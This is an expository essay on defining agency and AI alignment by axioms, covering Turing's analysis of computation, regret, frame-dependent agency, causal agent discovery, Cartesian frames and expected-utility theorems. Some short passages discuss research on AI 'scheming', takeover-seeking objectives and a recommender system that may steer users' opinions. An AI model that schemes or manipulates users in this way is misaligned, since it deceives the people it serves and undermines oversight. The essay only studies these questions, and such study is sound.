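# Defining agency and value alignment by axioms

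## What it means to define agency or alignment by axioms

Roughly speaking, an agent in artificial intelligence is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and an AI system is aligned if it does what people intend or value. Some researchers want definitions exact enough to use in proofs. They write down conditions that an agent or an aligned system ought to meet, and work out mathematically what any system meeting them must be like, before anyone decides how to build one. Economists have long studied rational choice this way, and in the 1930s logicians gave "computation" an exact meaning that has held up since. The work on agency and alignment is much less settled.

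### Words without agreed tests

People use the word "agent" for different things. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from one AI conference. The "agents" in the first are a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, while those in the second learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, but LangChain, a software company, requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. So competing benchmarks test different things under the same name. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents more simply, writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". But this distinction, like the minimum requirements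 Bent proposes, depends on what "goal" means.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese to show how hard it is to say what a system's goal is. Is the mouse's goal this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would legally owning the cheese satisfy it? An experimenter can answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese and watching what the mouse does, but someone must first decide which differences count. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that we can only measure how well a formal model fits a system. One can accept their examples and still find this conclusion less bleak than they do, because people can at least check how well a stated model fits.

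Definitions of "aligned" vary even more. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review of 172 papers, found definitions ranging from a broad goal with no direction for achieving it to one concerned only with preferences among norms. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals: doing the assigned task reliably, not worsening harmful social trends, and not pursuing objectives that lead to a takeover from humans. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a language model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Whether the training makes the model "more aligned" depends on which ideal is meant.

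The word is also easy to apply in hindsight. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Everyone involved might have approved, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on outcomes would relabel the system as misaligned. Anyone can make that charge after any bad outcome, and it is very hard to refute. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

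Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found the same problem in experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers thought she was combining words to describe it. Nobody had defined beforehand what would count as language, or how to distinguish it from an animal making signs until it got a treat. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues judged that the scheming research of the time could not support strong claims that AI systems scheme or that they don't, partly because it lacked a clear theory of what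 scheming is.

### Conditions and algorithms

A definition by axioms states what must be true of a system and leaves open how the system achieves it. For example, a program sorts a list if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input. Given 5, 2, 9, 2, it must return 2, 2, 5, 9. One program might insert items one by one into their places, while another might split the list in half, sort the halves and merge them. Both meet the condition. Anything proved from the condition alone holds for every program that meets it, including programs nobody has written yet.

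Such definitions can go wrong by leaving out half the condition. If a program's output only has to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example closer to AI, a tool that receives some hypotheses and an inequality and must either produce a checkable proof or answer "unknown". A tool that always answers "unknown" meets this condition, so a separate measure has to count how many statements the tool proves. Levine also describes a subtler failure, in which the tool correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Better training towards the same definition would not fix this, because the fault is in the definition.

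An axiom is a starting condition from which a researcher proves consequences. A desideratum is a property that people want a definition or a system to have, though it may be unattainable.

A representation theorem proves that anything meeting certain axioms can be described in a certain form. For example, suppose an agent can compare any two of a finite number of options, with ties allowed. Suppose also that whenever it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C. If each option's score is the number of options it is at least as good as, preferred options always have higher scores. The agent therefore chooses as though it were maximising a number, although the proof does not show that the agent contains such a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a similar result for choices between gambles.

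An impossibility theorem shows that nothing can meet every condition on a list. Suppose someone wants a method that sorts any three different items, learns about them only by asking which of two is larger, and never asks more than twice. Three items can stand in six orders, but two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four, so no such method exists. They have to give up one of the demands, and the easiest way is to allow a third question. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is the best-known result of this kind in social science.

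### Agent, environment and regret

Most of the mathematics uses one simple setting. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment supplies an observation, the agent responds with an action, the action may change the environment, and a new observation follows. In the notation of Levine, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far:

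$$h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, that gives the system's next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, which here means a whole course of events. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome if the agent follows the policy.

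Suppose a courier robot must cross a river every day. The bridge is open on 80% of days. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, driving to the bridge when it is closed is worth 0, and taking the ferry, which always runs, is worth 6. Before it sets out, the robot observes a light. In one version of the example, the light is green when the bridge is open and red when it is closed. In another, the wires are crossed and the colours are reversed.

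"Follow the light" is the policy of taking the bridge on green and the ferry on red. With a working light, it earns 10 on the 80% of days when the bridge is open and 6 on the rest, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 a day. With crossed wires, the robot takes the ferry when the bridge is open and drives to the bridge when it is closed, so the policy's expected utility is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 a day.

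Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the environment it is actually in. Writing $V_E(\pi)$ for the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, the regret is

$$\max_{\pi'} V_E(\pi') - V_E(\pi)$$

In both towns the best possible figure is 9.2.

| Policy | Utility, working light | Regret, working light | Utility, crossed wires | Regret, crossed wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
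| Follow the light | 9.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Do the opposite | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Always the bridge | 8 | 1.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Always the ferry | 6 | 3.2 | 6 | 3.2 |

No policy for a single day has zero regret in both towns. A robot that must act once, without knowing which town it is in, limits its worst-case regret to 1.2 by ignoring the light and taking the bridge.

This changes when the robot's choices can depend on its history. Suppose the robot can see by evening whether the bridge was open, whichever way it crossed. It can then follow the light on the first day, compare the colour with the state of the bridge, and read the light correctly from then on. Over 100 days in the town with crossed wires, its total regret is 4.4, compared with 440 for a robot that always follows the light.

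Expected utility also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how the system's environment behaves. If the robot's world model contains a working light, its own calculation gives 9.2 a day even in the town where it earns 4.8. A robot with a good goal can therefore still do badly because its model is wrong. Regret is calculated using the real environment, so it reveals the error.

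### Turing's definition of computation

Alan Turing's analysis of computation is the best precedent for what a good definition can do. In the early 1930s, mathematicians spoke of "effective" or "mechanical" methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method informally as a finite list of exact instructions that yields the result in finitely many steps, and that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. The last requirement is imprecise because it leaves "insight" undefined. We can recognise a mechanical method from this description, but we can't use it to prove that a problem has none.

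*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines computable numbers in terms of a machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine its next step, in which it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. A number is computable if some such machine keeps printing the binary digits of its fractional part forever.

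Turing gave several kinds of argument for this definition and admitted that all of them were at bottom "appeals to intuition". One starts from a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance (nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting). The clerk also needs only finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. A machine can copy each of the clerk's elementary steps. Turing also showed that his definition covers π, e and other numbers that mathematicians already knew how to calculate.

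Turing's definition also agreed with one that Alonzo Church had proposed independently, which used rules for substituting symbols and involved no machine. In an appendix, Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions pick out the same sequences, and later definitions by other logicians also matched. This agreement is strong evidence but not conclusive, because, as the logician Georg Kreisel objected, all the definitions might share one systematic error. An earlier candidate, the "primitive recursive" functions, looked as if it might include everything calculable until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it in 1928. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to Church, and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis.

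The definition let Turing prove that there are things no machine can do. He coded every machine as a whole number, which puts all of them in one list. A machine is good, in this proof, if it prints digits for ever. Suppose a machine D could always report correctly whether a number codes a good machine. Someone could then build a machine H that goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on, tests each number with D, and, on finding the r-th good machine, works out and prints the r-th digit of that machine's output. H would never get stuck, because D always answers and good machines always supply the digit, so H would be good. But when H reached its own number, its instructions for finding the next digit would amount to "find the digit that H prints here". It would loop without printing anything more, so it would not be good. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist.

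Turing used this to answer the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical method can decide if any given formula of basic logic is provable. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. No machine can decide in general whether another machine will ever print a 0, so none can decide in general whether a formula is provable.

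The step from "no machine" to "no method" depends on the definition, as Turing pointed out. Logicians have since tried to support that step with axioms, an idea that Gödel suggested to Church around 1934. In 1980, Robin Gandy stated four axioms for discrete mechanical devices and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such proofs convince only readers who already agree that the axioms capture the informal notion. The same limit applies to proofs from any axioms for agency.

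### What researchers hope for, and the order of the work

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme seeks a general mathematical theory of agents, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the hoped-for benefits. Researchers could prove within a model that a design is aligned, and would then only have to establish that the model's assumptions hold. Cryptographers work this way, and their proofs don't protect users when an assumption fails, such as when a password is easy to guess. A theory might also justify extending experimental results to systems of a new size or design. Even without calculations, it would give researchers a vocabulary, as thermodynamics gives engine designers "heat" and "entropy". Researchers disagree about whether agency has as definite a core as computation.

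Researchers follow a rough order, though they often return to earlier steps. First they choose what to take as given, such as a system's behaviour or its preferences. Then they state axioms about preference, derive a utility function from them, and argue about whether capable agents have to satisfy those axioms. Next, they need a definition of "goal" that rules something out. Otherwise it fails as the empty list did, because the robot that always takes the ferry is a perfect optimiser if its goal is to ride ferries. With such a definition, researchers can look for selection theorems, which prove that any system performing well enough across certain tasks must have a certain structure, such as a world model.

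The agents in many of these theorems have unlimited computing power and stand outside their environment. Real agents are embedded, meaning that they are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it, so the theory has to be adapted to them. Alignment also needs its own conditions, including some on how to combine the values of many people and others on corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. Researchers then have to check whether an actual AI system, which nobody built from a stated utility function, meets any of the conditions.

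## Choosing what the definition takes as given

Any definition of an agent has to start from terms it leaves undefined, and the choice of those terms affects what counts as an agent. For example, a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warmer. Whether it counts as an agent depends partly on whether the definition takes as given the thermostat's preferences, its inputs and outputs, what causes what, or only the physical state of the house.

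### Four starting points

Economists usually start from preferences, so they would take it as given that the thermostat ranks a room at 20 degrees above a room at 15. A few assumptions about such rankings lead to expected utility, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that control theory, game theory and the theory of learning from rewards all use expected utility successfully. But nobody can observe the thermostat's ranking. We would have to infer it from what the device does, after first deciding that the preference belongs to the thermostat and not to whoever set the dial.

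A second option is to start from a policy with fixed inputs and outputs. The thermostat's input is a temperature reading and its output is "on" or "off", so anyone can find its policy by warming and cooling the sensor. Fixing the inputs and outputs makes quantities such as regret easy to define, but it assumes someone has already decided where the thermostat ends and its environment begins. The policy alone is also compatible with many goals, as with the robot that always takes the ferry.

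Starting from a causal model means listing some variables and stating how each affects the others. The model then covers changes that nobody has made, such as swapping the heater for a cooler. This helps the definition exclude objects that produce a result by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as a valve does, but the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe. The drawback is that someone has to choose the variables.

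The most demanding option, which assumes the least about agents, is to start from a physical world with no agent marked in it. The definition then has to specify how to identify the thermostat, its inputs and its outputs.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we can describe one system at several levels and pick whichever suits our purpose. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises these levels. We can describe a thermostat by its material parts (the physical stance), by what its maker built it to do (the design stance), or by its beliefs and desires, such as a belief that the room is cold (the intentional stance). Dennett proposed, roughly, that a system is an agent if the intentional stance is useful for understanding it. The design stance already predicts nearly everything a thermostat does, so talk of beliefs adds little. But whether the intentional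 stance is useful depends on who is predicting and what else they know.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They use a definition that Barandiaran and two co-authors proposed in 2009, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A reference frame is a set of four commitments, one for judging each of these conditions.

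The thermostat's boundary could enclose just the sensor and switch, or the heater as well. Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person holding a stick, which might or might not count as part of the person. For systems that learn from rewards, the computer scientist Nan Jiang showed that even the best policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

Being the source of an action distinguishes a bird flapping its wings from a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. When a thermostat-controlled heater turns on, the source could be the thermostat, the cold air, or the engineer who did the wiring. Abel and colleagues use causal models to identify the source, and the answer can change with the variables in the model.

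The goal condition is the hardest. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" perfectly fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. We can exclude these goals with an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but that principle then becomes part of the frame.

A working thermostat's output changes with the temperature. One observer may count any such change as adaptation, while another may object that the thermostat never adapts because it always follows the same fixed rule.

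These four arguments differ in strength. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its heater are different systems, so it isn't surprising if they get different verdicts. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The dispute about adaptation also seems to be partly about words. A system whose output changes with its input doesn't necessarily have a rule that changes with experience. Once we separate these two properties, both observers should agree that an ordinary thermostat has only the first. I don't see an equally quick reply to the argument about goals.

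The final step also has a gap. Even if each condition depends on the frame, their combination may not, because a rock might meet each condition in some frame but never all four in the same one. The step would follow if we could choose the four commitments independently, since we could then combine the most generous ones, but the choice of boundary may limit which goals make sense.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without formally defining a frame or proving their claim, and they don't state what would refute it. Plausibly, either a definition that gives the same or nearly the same results in every reasonable frame, or an independently justified rule for choosing frames, would do so. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, is a precedent for the first. It depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by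 at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for complicated strings. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure of agency with a similar guarantee, although the measure takes a policy as given and so doesn't settle the boundary. A defender could reply that "reasonable" and "justified" also depend on a frame, but that objection applies equally to definitions of ordinary objects such as chairs.

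### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which can be tested by experiment. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, for most AI systems that learn from rewards, training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally won't adapt once it is frozen.

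The test itself is easiest to follow with a thermostat that learns. (Kenton and colleagues use a mouse looking for cheese on slippery ice, and the structure and numbers below are theirs.) Each evening the thermostat sends the command "warm" or "cool". The heating is unreliable, so the room follows the command with probability 0.75 and does the opposite otherwise. The occupants want a warm room on 90% of evenings and a cool one on the rest, and they report whether they were comfortable. "Warm" makes them comfortable with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and "cool" with probability 0.3, so the thermostat learns to send "warm". An experimenter then proceeds as follows:

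1. List the variables, here the command, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. Each has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the command is the thermostat's policy.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, allow the thermostat enough evenings to learn, and see if its policy changes. If the occupants now want warmth on only 10% of evenings, "warm" succeeds 30% of the time and the thermostat switches to "cool". It also switches if the occupants keep their old habits but someone rewires the heating so that the room follows the command only 25% of the time.
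3. Make the comfort reports independent of the room, and rewire the heating again. The policy no longer responds, so the room's temperature mattered only as a means to comfort. Comfort has no further effects in this model, so it isn't a means to anything else in it.
4. Disconnect the command from the room, and change the occupants' wishes again. The policy doesn't respond, because neither command achieves anything. Its earlier response was therefore due to what the command could achieve.

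The test classifies the command as a decision and comfort as the utility the decision serves. With an ordinary thermostat, the experimenter finds no response at step 2 and no decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five strong assumptions, this procedure identifies all the decisions and utilities correctly and groups them into the right agents. For example, every agent must choose optimally after every intervention and break ties consistently. The theorem therefore shows only that the test finds the agents in a system assumed to consist of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms. Under weaker conditions, something can pass the test without being an agent. The test also wrongly merges a human and a robot into a single agent when they share one utility. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reverses the direction of inference and recovers a causal model from an agent's choices.

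This definition allows some frame-dependence, because Kenton and colleagues agree that the choice of variables is a frame. Their advance is that once people agree on the variables, an experiment can settle the rest. They also restrict which variables people can choose. For example, people must know how to measure and change each variable, and no variable's value may logically rule out a value of another.

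### When a group is one agent

Suppose the learning thermostat contains two programs. The "critic" predicts how comfortable the occupants will be after each command, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The "actor" sends whichever command the critic scores highest, and its utility is that score. Neither program's utility is the occupants' comfort, yet the thermostat as a whole seems to pursue it. Many AI systems that learn from rewards have this design. Kenton and colleagues drew a simpler diagram with a single agent, but they didn't prove that it legitimately summarizes the detailed one.

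Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the proof for a system that acts once. A simpler model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if, for every intervention that the translation between them covers, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and making it in the simpler model. They show that the single-agent model meets this condition, and that its agent maximises the actual reward, which here would be comfort.

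They define an agent differently from Kenton and colleagues, requiring its policy to be a rational response to some utility function, whatever the rest of the system is doing. Any policy meets this condition if the utility function is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs in at least two circumstances. They then prove a result that rules out some collective agents. For example, if a building is full of ordinary thermostats, none of which would change its rule if anything else changed, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in a simpler model of the building. This holds provided that the simpler model preserves every distinction in the information the group acts on, and that every change in the model corresponds to some change in the building.

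Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They tested whether treating each country as one agent would predict how pollution changed when the citizens' preferences changed. Compared with a baseline that predicted no change, this approach reduced the error by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs that their votes impose on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. These results measure usefulness in Dennett's sense, but they depend on the form of utility function that the researchers gave the countries. The poor result for random dictators may mean only that the simulation's neural network couldn't learn the translation.

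### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide mathematics for the boundary itself. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of choices for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. With a thermostat and a window, there are four possible worlds:

| | Window closed | Window open |
|---|---|---|
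| **Heater on** | Warm room, high bill | Cool room, high bill |
| **Heater off** | Cool room, low bill | Cold room, low bill |

Here the thermostat chooses the row and the environment supplies the column, but other frames also fit the same four worlds. If we swap rows and columns, the agent is the person who opens the window, and the thermostat is part of the environment. We can also treat the household as the agent, with four joint choices and an environment that has only one state. Garrabrant and colleagues define precisely when one agent is a subagent of another, and by their definition the thermostat is a subagent of the household. Committing to a choice also creates a subagent. A thermostat that commits to leaving the heater on has only one row, and it is a subagent of the thermostat that still has both.

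The level of detail we record matters too. If we record only the size of the bill, the two columns become identical, and after we merge them the thermostat controls everything the table describes. If we record only whether the window is open, the two rows become identical, and the thermostat has no choice left.

Cartesian frames make one part of a reference frame exact and give rules for moving between frames, which Abel and colleagues don't attempt. But we can't use the theory to tell which frames contain a real agent, because it assumes that the agent can choose freely among the rows of its table, and we could write such a table even for a rock.

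### Finding agents in a world described without them

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is meant to do without a given boundary, because fixed inputs and outputs create a problem. An advanced AI system that controls the heating and watches the house through a camera can't predict what it will see from the laws of physics alone, since those laws don't include cameras. It also needs "bridge rules" that translate physics into pixels. These rules are complicated, and they distort which theories count as simple for the system. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera, which turns all the pixels black. "Physics changes whenever every pixel is black" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, so the system has to give it significant weight, although a physicist would find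 it absurd. Such a system also can't reason about how it came to exist, since its theories cover only its own observations.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) therefore uses hypotheses about the whole universe. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about what every program would output, and is used to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if, under the hypothesis, the physical world would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. If the physical possibilities in the two cases partly overlap, the universe is running the program only with some probability.

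The AI system can use this to find itself without anyone specifying where its camera is. It knows its own code, the program that computes its policy. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a cold room, it considers its program with "cold room" as the input, and compares a universe in which the output is "heater on" with one in which the output is "heater off". If the two differ physically, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a cold room.

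With ordinary probabilities, the method implies that more or less every program is always running, so Kosoy and Appel represent uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead. The theory also doesn't count copies of an agent because, Kosoy argues, there is no clear point at which a computer that performs each calculation twice to catch errors becomes two agents.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to find other agents by combining this method with a measure of goal-directedness. The resulting "agent detector" would take a hypothesis about the universe and return the agents in it. The plan is still informal, and Kosoy doesn't know whether the detector would treat a person's inputs as the light on the retina or the signals entering the brain, or whether it would count an inner monologue as an output.

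Physicalism has its own starting assumptions, chiefly that programs are the right things to look for and that values concern which programs run. In the original version, an agent could never prefer that the universe run fewer programs, so the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome, although many people can imagine worse ones. Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy later reported a "seemingly satisfactory solution" and renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism".

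### When redescription changes the verdict

A bad starting point often reveals itself when someone redescribes the same system and reaches a different verdict. Kenton and colleagues show this for their own test with a thermometer, its blueprint, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | What the decision serves |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
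| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They argue that these verdicts are consistent. When the blueprint is missing, the designer's choice becomes part of the thermometer's mechanism, and someone did decide to make that kind of thermometer. This is fair, but a reader who sees only the middle model could easily conclude that the thermometer itself is an agent.

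A changed verdict counts much more against a definition when the two descriptions contain the same information. Suppose a thermostat has two "on" settings with identical effects. Its Cartesian frame has three rows, two of them the same, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the frame with the duplicate removed. A measure of agency that counted options would give the thermostat a score of three in the first frame and two in the second, so the score would partly depend on how someone had written the table.

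Starting points can also omit too much, which can affect judgements about safety. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model came from. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the system's policy. The system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original diagram fits whether or not the model was trained on past clicks, so it can't show whether the system is safe.

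## Deriving a utility function from axioms about preference

The standard way for economists to derive a utility function from preferences is to use a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The four axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to update a file. The possible outcomes are that the assistant updates the file, does nothing, or deletes the file by mistake. One lottery over these outcomes is an 80% chance of updating the file and a 20% chance of deleting it.

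If $A$ and $B$ are lotteries, $pA + (1-p)B$ is the lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise. $A \succsim B$ means that the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$. If $B \succsim A$ is also true, the agent is indifferent, written $A \sim B$. If not, it strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms as follows, for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

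- Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. The agent has a break-even point between a middling option and a gamble on a better and a worse one.

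Completeness allows indifference but not the absence of any preference, which is how some philosophers describe a choice between justice and mercy.

Independence works in both directions, so a ranking of the mixtures must also hold for the original lotteries. Suppose success and deletion are the only outcomes, and an assistant likes certain success best but considers every lottery with any chance of deletion exactly as bad as certain deletion. This assistant satisfies the other three axioms, and mixing never reverses its rankings. But it violates independence, because it strictly prefers success to deletion and becomes indifferent once we mix some chance of deletion into both. No expected utility describes its preferences, because a 99% chance of success would have to score higher than a 1% chance, and the assistant ranks the two equally.

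### From the axioms to numbers

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_x A(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x B(x)\,u(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is the probability that lottery $A$ gives to outcome $x$. We can see why by constructing $u$ for the assistant. It ranks "task done" highest and "file deleted" lowest, so give these utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, some lottery over the two is exactly as good as "nothing done". Suppose the assistant is indifferent when that lottery has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of deletion. Then "nothing done" has utility 0.7.

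Consider two plans that the assistant hasn't compared before. The cautious plan has a 40% chance of doing the task and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The bold plan has an 80% chance of doing the task and a 20% chance of deleting the file. By independence, we can replace "nothing done" in the cautious plan with the 70/30 lottery, and the assistant will find the new plan equally good. Its chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and its chance of deletion is 0.18. Both plans are now lotteries over the best and worst outcomes. Independence also implies that the assistant prefers whichever has the larger chance of the best outcome, so it must prefer the cautious plan, since 0.82 is greater than 0.80.

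These figures are also the plans' expected utilities. The same replacement works for any finite number of outcomes, so this is essentially the whole proof that a utility function exists. The converse is easier, because expected utilities are averages, which satisfy the axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem for finite sets of outcomes in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

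The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so we can replace $u$ with $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Multiplying by 100 and subtracting 50 gives "task done" 50, "nothing done" 20 and "file deleted" −50. The plans then score 32 and 30, in the same order as before. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. Here, the gap between deletion and doing nothing is always 7/3 times the gap between doing nothing and success. We also can't use the numbers to compare agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that two people with identical preferences could differ in how much they care, with one finding the options excellent or terrible and the other finding them all rather bad.

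A ranking of outcomes without lotteries would give us much less. Suppose we score each outcome by how many outcomes, including itself, it is at least as good as. Then "task done" gets 3, "nothing done" 2 and "file deleted" 1. These scores order the outcomes correctly, but averaging them wrongly ranks the bold plan, at 2.6, above the cautious plan, at 2.4.

Like the simpler theorem about rankings, this one doesn't show that the agent contains such numbers. An assistant that looked up every choice in a huge table could also satisfy the axioms. We obtained 0.7 from the assistant's preferences, so the theorem alone gives no reason to think the number causes them. Abel and Ho (2026) similarly argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility such as 4.3 has meaning only by referring to a preference ordering.

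The theorem also does not show that any particular system satisfies the axioms. Philosophers disagree about whether capable agents must satisfy them, and about "money pump" arguments, in which a trader exploits an agent's preferences through a series of trades. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's choices satisfy the axioms.

### Preferences that violate the axioms

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known violation of independence in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the lottery chosen:

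| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| $L_2$ | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| $L_3$ | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| $L_4$ | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer $L_2$ to $L_1$, because they would rather have $2400 for certain than risk getting nothing. They also prefer $L_3$ to $L_4$, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. If $u(0) = 0$, preferring $L_2$ to $L_1$ requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, since tickets 35–100 contribute equally to both lotteries. Preferring $L_3$ to $L_4$ requires the opposite inequality.

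One response is that we have described the outcomes badly. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2400 may be worse than simply getting nothing, and treating these as different outcomes removes the contradiction. But this method can rescue almost any set of choices, which leaves the axioms ruling out almost nothing. Lara Buchak instead replaces Savage's version of independence with a weaker axiom and derives a formula that includes the agent's attitude to risk.

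Sensible-looking instructions can also violate independence. Suppose an assistant must keep the chance of deleting the file at or below 5% and, within that limit, make success as likely as possible. It prefers doing nothing to a plan with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of deletion, because the plan exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, and the assistant will do nothing if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, choosing the plan for tails gives a 45% chance of success and a 5% chance of deletion. This is within the limit, so the assistant prefers it to doing nothing on either result. But if the coin lands tails, the assistant faces its original choice and prefers to do nothing. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. I think the example counts against this way of writing the limit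 at least as much as against the axiom.

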